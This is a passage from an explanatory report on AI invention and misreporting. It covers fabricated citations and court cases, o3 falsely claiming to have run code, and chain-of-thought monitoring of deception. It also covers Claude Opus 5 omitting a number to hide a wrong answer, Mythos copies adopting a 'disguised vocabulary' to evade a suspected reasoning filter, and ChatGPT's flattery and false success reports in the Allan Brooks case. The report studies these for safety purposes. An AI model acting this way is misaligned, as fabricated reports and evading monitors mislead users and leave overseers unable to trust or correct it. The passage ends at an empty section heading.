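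Part of the gap probably comes from which references the Lancet group checked. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the group verified only references with a standard identification number, about 97 million out of 126 million. References invented by a model may well lack such a number, and the group would have skipped those. The Lancet figure is therefore probably closer to a minimum, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues depends on the baseline being right. Both show a steep rise, so the increase in invented references is much better established than how common they are.

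#### What people publish and what models write

These audits count the invented references that people published, so they don't measure how often models invent them. The count also depends on how often authors ask a model for references and how many of the results they check. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9–91.4% of the references that models wrote were invented. The published rates are far lower, presumably because authors find most references themselves and remove some of the invented ones.

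Suppose that 5% of the references in a field come from models, that 20% of those are invented, and that authors catch 60% of the invented ones. Then 0.4% of published references are invented. If a new model invents references half as often but authors use it three times as much, the published rate rises to 0.6%. The increase since 2024 is therefore not evidence that models have become worse at citing.

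Invented references can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues identified a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A reader who searches for one of these titles will find an entry for it, just as a programmer will find an invented package once someone has registered its name.

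### Court cases

Invented court decisions are better known than invented articles, partly because judges write about them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the citations instead of correcting them.

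This case is in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that had 2,184 entries on October 10, 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States. The database had 1,455 entries on May 17, so it grew by about five a day, though some of the new entries may be older cases that Charlotin had just found.

A case qualifies for the database if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Because the database counts rulings, an invented case doesn't appear if nobody notices it or if the lawyer withdraws it before the judge comments on it. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so the count can't be turned into an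 error rate. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably become better at spotting invented cases, which would add entries even if the number of bad filings stayed the same.

Some entries involve real decisions that lawyers described wrongly. For *Mata v. Avianca*, Charlotin lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. A clerk can identify an invented case in a few minutes by looking it up, but has to read a real case to discover that a lawyer has misdescribed it.

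Tools that search real legal databases before answering reduce the first problem more than the second. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in leading tools of this kind.

### Questions about supplied documents

A user can also give a model the documents that contain the answer, such as a company's contracts, and ask it to rely on them. Anything in the reply that is not in the documents is then an invention, and the user can check by searching them.

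Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models with downloadable weights this way. Roig created a database of made-up facts and used templates to turn it into documents, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions were traps that asked about a person or thing that appeared in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document left out. If the documents were leases, for example, a trap question might ask what rent a bakery pays when no lease mentions a bakery, so any specific amount in the answer would be invented.

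The rates below are shares of these trap questions, not of all answers. "Context length" is the amount of text given to the model, and 32,000 tokens is about 24,000 English words.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
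| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers at the shortest length, and the median model invented an answer to about 25% of the trap questions. Most models did worse with more text, and at 200,000 tokens none had a rate below 10%. But only 11 models were tested at that length, and GLM 4.5 was not among them, so the best models may have rates below 10%.

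A model could be good at finding facts and still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document, but it invented an answer to about half of the trap questions. A company that tests a model only on questions with answers would miss this problem. Larger models weren't always more reliable, either. Llama 3.1 405B did better than the 70B version, but its invention rate of 26.51% was still far above those of several smaller models from other developers.

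Roig also argues against the common advice to set the temperature to zero for factual work. A higher temperature gave fewer inventions in 48 of 90 comparisons, and zero gave fewer in the other 42. This nearly even split shows that a temperature of zero does not prevent invention, but not that a higher temperature is better.

The study used 172 billion tokens, over 99% of them model input. This scale makes the averages precise, but the documents were artificial and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates above are also each model's best across several temperatures and types of hardware, so a typical setup would do somewhat worse.

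### Code that a model says it ran

Models also claim to have done things that they have not done. In April 2025, the research group Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. The model could not run code in these tests, but it often claimed that it had.

When a user questioned such a claim, o3 sometimes defended it with technical detail. According to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for programmers, o3 wrote that it had measured one set of timings outside ChatGPT and copied in the numbers. It described the machine as a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory, gave the versions of macOS and Python, and added that no other heavy programs were running. In another conversation, about generating a random prime number, it made up steps it claimed to have taken and then made excuses for the errors.

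A language model does not own a laptop, so this account could not have been true. But a careful programmer would include such details in a real report, and training text probably contains many such reports. The details make the claim more convincing to a reader, although a model can write them as easily as `drop_outliers`.

The way a chat system stores its history may contribute to invented accounts of a model's actions. If the system deletes the reasoning text after each reply, a model that is later asked how it got a number has no record of what it did. It can say so, or it can make up a plausible account. As with factual questions, training that gives no credit for "I don't know" would favour making one up.

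Transluce found similar behaviour in the earlier models o1 and o3-mini. It produced many of the conversations automatically to find false claims, so the results don't show how often ordinary users encountered them.

### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI has published rates for several related failures. In one test, it asked models about charts in scientific papers but removed the charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 answered anyway 87% of the time and GPT-5 9%. Another test used a web browsing tool that returned errors, and a third used coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

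OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) added two newer models. All results below are for the versions that reason before they answer.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image (answer format not stated) | 87% | 9% | | |
| Missing image, lenient format | | | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict format | | | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
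| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Targeted training probably explains much of why GPT-5's rates are low. OpenAI gave the model tasks with disabled tools or missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The tests closely resemble that training, so they may overstate how honest the model is in situations the training did not cover.

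The improvement on missing images did not last. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's high rate partly to prompts with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed even though they left no room to mention the missing chart. That explains the difference between 88.8% and the 54% measured with a more lenient format, but 54% is still well above GPT-5.1's rate with the same lenient format. A strict format also makes an invented answer more dangerous, because a program that expects an integer will accept the number without any sign that the chart was missing.

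GPT-5.2 did best of the four on real traffic, where missing images are presumably rare. In that test, another model read the reasoning text and flagged replies that misrepresented the reasoning or what the tested model had done. Besides false reports of actions, this includes invented facts and citations, and answers that sound more certain than the reasoning behind them.

In OpenAI's check of the monitor for the GPT-5 card, 81% of the flagged conversations were deceptive, and the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so correcting for them would change o3's 4.8% to about 4.6%. But if deceptive conversations were more common in the test set than in real traffic, a larger share of the flags on real traffic would be false alarms, and the true rate would be lower.

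#### Results from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes an attempt to predict deception before release. Researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. They concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to cause a very large increase in deceptive behaviour. This is a weak assurance because it doesn't rule out a moderate increase, and the conversations reflect how people used the older model.

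The card's safety tests don't cover missing images, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem in GPT-5.2. One result from its health tests suggests something similar may remain. GPT-5.4 asked users for much less additional information than GPT-5.2 did, and OpenAI lists this as a weakness when important details may be missing. GPT-5.4 still did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on the health criteria that doctors agreed on.

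This kind of monitoring works only if the reasoning text reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.4 could control its reasoning text on request, for example by avoiding certain words. The model succeeded only 0.3% of the time when the text was 10,000 characters long. This suggests that it would have difficulty hiding a false report from a monitor, at least when the reasoning is long.

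### Misreporting and misjudging

A false statement about finished work can have two quite different causes. The model may misreport what it did, or it may report its actions accurately but misjudge the result. Suppose an agent has to remove the absurd prices from the table of house sales:

| What the log shows | What the agent says | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| It ran no tests | "I ran the tests and they pass" | Misreporting |
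| It ran the tests and two failed | "I ran the tests and they pass" | Misreporting |
| It ran the tests and they passed, but its cut-off also removed genuine sales of expensive houses | "The tests pass and the data is now clean" | Misjudging |

The log is enough to detect the first two cases. In the third, the log supports everything the agent said about its actions, but the agent was wrong to use the word "clean". Finding that mistake requires a better test or a person who knows the housing market.

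OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive only if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so its definition covers only misreporting. Its tests do not separate misreporting from poor decisions as clearly. In some of the impossible coding tasks, the request didn't match the code the model had been given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing program from scratch, which was a poor decision but not a false report. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign" because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely claim success.

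The two problems may also need different training. From o3 to GPT-5, the rate of answering questions about missing images fell from 87% to 9%, but the rate of correctly declining to answer on AbstentionBench, a set of questions with no definite answer, rose only from 44% to 53%. Flawed questions are often harder to notice than missing images, so training a model to admit an obvious obstacle seems to help it much less in recognising a subtle one.

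## Undefined terms in the prose of newer models

Readers can compare an agent's report with its log only if they can tell what the report claims. From June 2026, many programmers complained that they often couldn't because newer models explain finished work with stacked metaphors and labels that the models coined themselves. One programmer described spending hours trying to work out what a "load-bearing pinned gate" was.

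Most of the complaints concern two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. In a typical example, a user wanted to make a document more readable. Claude proposed starting with the overview as "the register-calibration piece", because that was where the "skimmability goal bites hardest", and leaving "the bulk ports" for later. The user took this to mean rewriting the short overview first, agreeing on a style, and then rewriting the longer sections. The advice was sensible, but the user had to work out that "register" meant writing style and that a "port" was a rewritten section.

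Other users describe related habits:

- Claude gives a new name to something that already has one in the code, then refers to it as "the" something, as if the reader had met it before.
- It writes code comments that cite its own working notes, which nobody else who reads the code will have.
- It mentions an earlier discussion that the user doesn't remember, possibly because the discussion took place only in its reasoning text.

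Reports about other companies' models are mixed. Several people frustrated with Claude say OpenAI's GPT-5.6 writes much more plainly, and one says the same of xAI's Grok. Another user says the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI use too much jargon and too many invented terms.

These complaints are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, so they can't show how common the problem is or which company's models are worst. A few users wondered whether burnout or trouble concentrating was making the text seem harder to read. The complaints also don't show how later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 write.

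### Telling shorthand from technobabble

Unlike technobabble, a sentence full of coined labels may make a precise claim, but in shorthand the model never explained. A model can avoid one of these problems and still have the other. For example, earlier Claude models scored best at rejecting nonsense questions, but most of the complaints about jargon are about their successors.

A user can tell the two apart by asking for definitions and checking them against the code, as with the "drain guard". Suppose an agent has been cleaning the table of house sales and reports, "The price gate is load-bearing for the monthly summary, so I pinned it." The user asks what the terms mean and checks each answer.

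| Term | The agent's definition | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price gate | The line that removes sales above a maximum price | Find the line in the code | Correct |
| Pinned | The code now uses a fixed maximum of $5 million instead of calculating one for each file | Look for the number | Correct |
| Load-bearing | The monthly summary would be wrong without that line | Delete the line and run the summary again | False, because the summary does not change |

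The summary doesn't change because it reads the original file instead of the cleaned table, so it still includes the absurd prices. In plain English, the agent had said, "The monthly summary relies on the line that removes very high prices, so I gave that line a fixed maximum of $5 million." That claim is clear but partly false. The jargon made the mistake harder to notice, but the sentence was not technobabble. It would have been technobabble if the agent could only define "load-bearing" as "central to the integrity of the pipeline", because no test could show that to be wrong.

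The user could also guard against made-up definitions by asking the same question in two separate copies of the conversation. If "price gate" means a line of code in one and a database setting in the other, the label probably never had a settled meaning.

Some of the words are ordinary figures of speech. "Load-bearing" normally describes a wall that supports part of a building, but people also use it for anything that something else depends on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses it this way in a passage about a question that matters less to the company's risk assessment. The prose becomes difficult to understand when models combine such words with unexplained labels like "pinned gate".

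### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's own testing partly supports the complaints. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, describes feedback from people who used the model before release. Themes included "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" and the model volunteering less explanation of what it was doing. Anthropic gives no figures for these and says that none of the feedback was entirely new compared with past models.

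There is more evidence about reasoning text. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few types of task, when the model worked for a long time, its reasoning text became unreadable, with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model typically returned to normal writing shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

In the most extreme example, the model started a card puzzle in understandable English but later wrote long strings of card names, arrows and skull emojis joined by hyphens. Some parts are still decipherable. For instance, "9♥-window" seems to mean the series of moves during which the nine of hearts occupies a temporary space, and it would be a good label in private notes.

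Anthropic also ran about 2,900 test sessions per model and had another model score how hard the reasoning text was to follow. Mythos 5's reasoning was clearly harder to follow than that of the three earlier models. Anthropic found "some increase" for Claude Sonnet 5 too, and gives an example in which the model reasoned about a maths problem almost entirely in capitals, with no spaces between most words, though a patient reader can follow parts of it.

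Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's reasoning text was harder to follow than Claude Opus 4.8's. Internal users complained about over-dramatic phrasing, a condescending tone and confident claims that the model later took back theatrically. Anthropic's list of their main complaints does not include coined terms.

These scores are weak evidence about replies, because they cover only the reasoning text. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rate of undefined terms in replies. Researchers could estimate one much as they count invented packages. A program would extract each label from a reply and look for it in the earlier conversation, the code and a technical dictionary. It would miss ordinary words that a model uses in a private sense, such as "gate", so people would have to check those.

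### Whether odd reasoning vocabulary has a stable meaning

If models do carry shorthand over from their reasoning text, it matters whether that shorthand has a consistent meaning, because a reader can ask for the definition of a private abbreviation but not of a filler word, which has none.

People who study reasoning text disagree about the undefined terms in it. Much of the argument concerns OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning text contained passages such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In one set of tests, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

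One side argues that words drift towards new meanings during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing keeps the reasoning readable, much as private notes can become unreadable to anyone but their writer. This side points out that some unusual terms already had recognisable uses in o3 before its safety training. Testers also found that when GPT-5.3-Codex, another OpenAI model, used foreign words in its English reasoning, they often made sense in context.

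Others think that much of the odd vocabulary serves no useful purpose. In one case, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. Models also seem to have trouble interpreting some of the odd words when they appear in a prompt, which would be surprising if the words had a fixed meaning. But a model may treat its own reasoning differently from a user's text, so the evidence from prompts isn't conclusive.

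Both sides now think o3's extreme repetition probably had no function, and the person arguing for drifting meanings says it came almost entirely from safety training. The two sides still disagree about whether the meanings of words would drift by default in other models.

An analysis of DeepSeek V3.2 gives some evidence against the idea that models are inventing an efficient new language. While solving logic puzzles about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations take two tokens each, while the full words take one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The model also made a Chinese spelling mistake that people make when they type by sound and choose the wrong character. Both details suggest that it was imitating hurried human notes. That would make its shorthand easier to decode than o3's, at least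 for someone who knows what the notes are about.

*Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, an online discussion, quotes a finding that every model trained by this kind of reinforcement learning "except Claude" often produced unreadable reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ did worst. The finding concerns older models, and Anthropic's recent reports suggest that Claude's advantage has shrunk. One participant in the discussion was less worried about o3, because a trained reader could probably still find the relevant information in its strange text.

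### Why undefined terms reach the reader

There are three main explanations for the jargon in replies, and more than one could be right.

#### Shorthand from long tasks

An agent may work for hours before it reports to the user. It writes reasoning and plans as it works, and may exchange messages with other agents. If it calls a check "the gate" early on, the label stays in the text it uses to predict each later token. By the end, "the gate" looks like an established term, although the user has never seen it.

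Anthropic's training transcripts show that models coin labels during long tasks but typically switch back to normal writing before replying, so the labels would reach the reader only if they carried over into the reply. Some users' reports suggest that this can happen. One user says that vague terms from Claude's plans keep turning up in its code and comments. Another noticed after about 30 rounds of changes that Claude was telling other agents to copy the project's "existing verbose comment style", which Claude had started. By then, the project had nearly three times as much commentary as code.

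The same kind of leak can happen with other companies' models. A user of GPT-5.6 Luna says that its reasoning appeared in a reply once or twice, as a long series of fragments about whether the final response was complete.

Odd reasoning text can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's reasoning text is reputed to be the strangest of any company's, yet people who dislike Claude's writing often switch to GPT-5.6 because they find it clearer. With the right training, a model can apparently write differently for its users than it does in its reasoning.

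#### Reward for sounding thorough

Developers often use another model to grade replies during training, and a model may learn to write whatever impresses the grader. Anthropic found direct evidence of this for some habits of presentation:

1. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activity on similar phrases that mentioned grading. The difference gave them a signal for awareness of a grader.
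2. They suppressed this signal while the model worked on coding tasks from its training, choosing tasks where a model could easily exploit the grader.
3. They counted three habits in the text meant for users, namely presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, advertising its own good conduct, and declaring that it was following the user's instructions.

When the researchers suppressed the signal, all three habits became less common and the model's reward for its behaviour fell, but the content of its solutions mostly stayed the same. This suggests that graders had rewarded the model for how it presented its work. Anthropic says the habits are "not even obviously desirable".

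The experiment did not count coined terms, so it doesn't show that graders reward jargon. The researchers also used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and they found much less awareness of graders in real use. Still, the experiment makes the explanation more plausible, as does the finding that training on human approval can increase empty rhetoric. The explanation would account for dramatic phrasing and long lists of checks better than for a private name for a line of code. A grader that has seen the whole task might not penalize such a name, but it would have no obvious reason to reward it.

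#### Vagueness that hides errors

Some users think models write vaguely because vague statements are harder to prove wrong. Anthropic documents two cases in which Claude Opus 5 hid a weak answer in a similar way.

In one example, a multiple-choice question asked for a company's net working capital, which is its current assets minus its current liabilities. The model calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, which was not an option. It guessed that the correct answer was listed as J, about 3,600. In its reasoning, it wrote that showing the 2,400 would expose the mismatch, so it would leave that number out. Its reply gave the formula and the wrong result as if the result followed from the formula.

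In the other, the model had to work out how a pattern would look on a folded cube. Its reasoning text shows that it guessed B because the puzzle looked familiar. It told the user that only one option "keeps the diagonal orientations consistent at the shared edges", which suggests a careful comparison that the model had not made.

Anthropic found misleading accounts at least as serious as the first case in fewer than 0.01% of the replies it monitored. Overconfident answers like the one in the second case were the clearest worrying pattern in its review of training, and most involved mathematics. Neither case contains a coined label, so they show that a model can cover a guess with vague or incomplete prose, but not that it writes "pinned gate" for that reason.

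Models can also choose obscure words deliberately. In one incident, several copies of Mythos 5 were accidentally sharing a workspace and shutting down each other's programs. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic describes this as very rare, and the copies were not trying to confuse a user.

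A better test of this explanation, which nobody seems to have run, would compare many statements with and without undefined terms. If models were using the terms to hide errors, the statements that contain them should be wrong more often, particularly where the reasoning text expresses doubt.

The best explanation for coined labels is probably that they are shorthand from long tasks, since many of them turn out to refer to something real. Some users suspect, without offering good evidence, that Anthropic uses odd vocabulary on purpose, either to identify models trained on Claude's output or to charge for more tokens.

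### Remedies that users describe

Many users ask for plain language, with mixed results. None of the remedies below comes from a controlled comparison.

Several people recommend ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry developed for maintenance manuals. It limits writers to short sentences and a dictionary of approved words, most of which have only one meaning. One user says asking Claude to follow it was a huge improvement, although the results can be repetitive. Another says it helped only a little and the text was still too long.

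Simplified Technical English may not prevent undefined labels, because it allows writers to use technical names that are not in its dictionary. A model could treat "price gate" as a technical name and write a short, grammatical sentence that is just as hard to understand.

More specific instructions may work better. One user found that asking for simple language removed too many details, and got better results by telling the model to make clear what each pronoun refers to and to supply any context the reader might lack. Another asks for descriptions of code changes that assume no knowledge of the project, and says the results need little trimming.

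Standing instructions seem less reliable. Some users put their preferences in a file that Claude reads at the start of each task, but say that Claude ignores them, especially as the conversation gets longer. Others ask for a plain version only at the end, partly because they worry that style rules could make the work itself worse. One person keeps the original text for the agents to use later and reads only the simplified version. Starting a new conversation can also help, since it removes the old labels from the model's context.

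A plain rewrite can leave out a problem that the original mentioned, and it can repeat a false claim in clearer words. In the house-sales example, a plain version would still say that the monthly summary relies on the maximum price. The user would understand the claim immediately but would still have to run the summary to find out it was false.

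## Pseudo-scientific theories and why readers believe them

Undefined terms can also build up around a user's idea. The user offers a loose thought, the model gives it a technical name, and later replies use the name as if it belonged to an established field. After enough replies, the conversation can contain a theory that nobody has tested.

### How a theory grows

Suppose a user remarks that marketing plans seem to "snap" when a company cuts the budget. A conversation could then go like this:

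1. The model praises the remark and suggests calling the property "tensile strength".
2. The user asks what affects it, and the model lists three components.
3. The user asks how to measure it, and the model writes a formula with a weight for each component.
4. The model applies the formula and reports that the user's plan scores 0.7, so it can absorb a 30% cut.

Nobody has compared these scores with the outcomes of any real plans. But the new term stays in the conversation, as an agent's coined labels do, and by the fourth step the exchange looks like a discussion of an existing method. There is also no obvious moment to object, because the user's first remark makes sense, unlike a single nonsense question, and each later step adds only a little.

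### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He talked to it for about 300 hours over 21 days, then gave the transcript to the New York Times. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, according to the newspaper's report, available on DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

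#### A name before any principles

The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. Brooks, who had not finished high school, then said that current methods of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, saw this as the point where ChatGPT shifted from accurate replies to flattery. ChatGPT soon called his vague idea about "temporal math" revolutionary.

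That name was too close to temporal logic, an existing field, so Brooks asked ChatGPT to help find another. According to the news site Futurism, they settled on "chronoarithmics" for its "strong, clear identity", and ChatGPT asked whether he was ready to start framing the core principles under the new name.

The theory's main claim was that numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time to reflect dynamic values. ChatGPT said this could help with logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics. But the claim doesn't identify any calculation that would come out differently, so it can't be checked. Terence Tao, a mathematician the newspaper consulted, said the work blurred the precise mathematical meanings of terms with their informal ones.

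#### The supposed tests

When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to break the standard encryption that protects payments and messages. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported that they had worked, much as o3 invented accounts of running code. It also falsely claimed that it could keep working while Brooks slept.

The false result made the theory seem urgent, because anyone who could break standard encryption would threaten computer security everywhere. ChatGPT drafted warnings, and Brooks sent them to security professionals and government agencies. One mathematician at a US agency replied and asked for proof. ChatGPT presented the others' silence as evidence for the theory, telling Brooks that they hadn't replied because his findings were so serious. It later told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

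Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. It reassured him each time, but this was a poor test because every answer continued a conversation that already treated the discovery as real.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Adler also ran automatic classifiers on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages. The classifiers labelled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special.

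#### How it ended

Brooks eventually described the work to Google's Gemini, which he used for his job. Gemini put the chances of it being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which said after a long exchange that the discovery was not real.

To test whether Gemini was the better model, the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the original conversation and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, including by confirming the breakthroughs. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that starting a new conversation helped more than changing models.

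A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs that Brooks had a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought his cannabis use was significant, but the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Several of his friends also came to believe in the discovery after he told them about it, so the theory could convince people who had not spent weeks talking to ChatGPT. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

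### Measuring escalation

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, from 2025, was an early attempt to measure how often models encourage pseudo-scientific theories. In 30 simulated conversations, the language model Kimi K2 plays an impressionable user who drifts towards delusional ideas, and a language model grades the tested model's replies. The Decoder reported safety scores above 86 for GPT-5 and o3, but 22.4 for one version of DeepSeek-R1.

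A simulated user is cheap and lets researchers test every model with a similar person, but the results depend on the character being simulated. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly with Spiral-Bench's character and quite well in another test that used different characters. A simulated user also has no job, friends or need for sleep, and may keep escalating when a real person would lose interest.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which Paech co-wrote, found that the behaviour of GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed considerably between the ChatGPT website and the API that programmers use. This is a problem for automated tests, which normally use the API. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, half through each route, and two research assistants graded each one. On the website, GPT-5 flattered users less and reinforced fewer delusions than GPT-4o. But most of the 14 opening messages concerned mania, psychosis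 or conspiracies, and only one was about developing a theory.

#### Replaying real conversations

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations instead. Their transcripts came from 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusions, from using chatbots. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers select excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. There are 589 different excerpts.
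2. They give the tested model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and it writes the next reply.
3. GPT-5.1 scores the reply from 0 to 10 for that behaviour, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no.
4. They discard the reply, return to the original conversation and repeat the process at the user's next message.

The table shows how often replies counted as showing the tested behaviour, for two groups of behaviours. The sycophantic group includes telling users that their ideas have grand significance.

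| Model | Delusional | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | About 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | About 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% |

Across all the models, the delusional rate ranged from 11.2% for GPT-5.4-mini to 70.0% for Grok 4.20 without reasoning.

Every model did better than the original chatbots, partly because the researchers chose excerpts in which the originals had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those original replies, yet its rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. The original users may also have had memory or other settings that the test lacked. The 50.3% is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models, and GPT-5.4 still did much better. Newer models were not always better, however, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4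 Turbo.

A low delusional rate is not always a sign of good judgement. Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates, but in the excerpts about suicide or violence it discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Its delusional rate may be low simply because it engaged less with what users wrote.

#### Longer conversations and reasoning

Moore and colleagues also found that adding 100 earlier messages raised the delusional rate by about 4 percentage points, even after they allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Brooks's conversation ran to more than 5,000 exchanges, so tests with 20 messages probably understate the risk in cases like his.

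More reasoning made little difference. One possible explanation comes from a larger Qwen model, whose reasoning text often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or roleplay. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the narrative. Models sometimes treat nonsense questions as metaphors in a similar way. However, the user may not know that the model is treating the conversation as fiction.

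One weakness of replaying real conversations is that the history contains another chatbot's replies, and a careful model might have stopped the theory from developing long before that point. The grader agreed with human labels only moderately well (77.9% accuracy). The rates come from 18 people's unusually troubled conversations, so they don't represent ordinary use. The tested models include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger ones have come out since.

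### Testing a supposed breakthrough

Someone who suspects that a model has misled them about a theory can check for the warning signs listed in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a guide on the forum LessWrong. The theory often combines several fields, uses words such as "quantum", "fractal" and "emergent", and comes from someone who has not published in the area. The model may have told the person that they are not crazy, or that their own scepticism shows the theory is valid, and experts may not be replying to them.

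The first check takes a few minutes:

1. Open a strong model that has never seen the theory, with memory and personal settings turned off.
2. Decide how much its verdict will count before reading it.
3. Attach a description of the theory without saying whose it is, since models tend to approve of users' own work.
4. Ask whether it is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and how likely each possible explanation is. The suggested prompt also mentions that models have fooled people into thinking they were doing research.

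The guide warns against showing an unfavorable verdict to the original model, which will probably argue it away. ChatGPT did give in when Brooks confronted it, but only after a long exchange.

This check could fail because a fresh model can still accept nonsense, as the BullshitBench results show, and eggsyntax later judged Gemini too inclined to flatter users even with this prompt. The prompt's warning could also make a model too suspicious of a good idea from an outsider. Testing the prompt on real but unfamiliar research would show how often that happens.

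The second check is more reliable but takes more work. The person writes down a specific numerical prediction, publishes it, and then runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. The guide recommends asking experts only after that, with a short description that makes no claims about the idea's importance.

The claim about encryption would have been easy to test, even for someone who didn't understand chronoarithmics. A friend could have encrypted a short message with standard software and sent Brooks only the encrypted file. If ChatGPT's program worked, it would have recovered the message.

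Some readers of the guide objected that good science doesn't always start with a testable hypothesis. It can also, for example, explain existing observations or build new equipment. One suggested asking instead whether the person knows the current state of the field. In reply, eggsyntax agreed with much of this but worried that people who had been fooled would treat any exception as applying to them. Requiring a testable hypothesis is sensible for a first check, though it may discourage a few people with good ideas.

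#### When the mathematics is real

A theory can have substance even if a model helped produce it or its terminology is unfamiliar. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Radboud University describes this as something people had considered impossible. A computer program verified that each step of the proof follows from the earlier ones.

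A checker of this kind can accept newly invented terms only if they have exact definitions. "Numbers emerge over time" would fail until someone defined "emerge" precisely. People still have to confirm that the checked statement matches the author's description of it, because a model could give a grand name to a trivial result and prove it correctly.

### Why readers find it convincing

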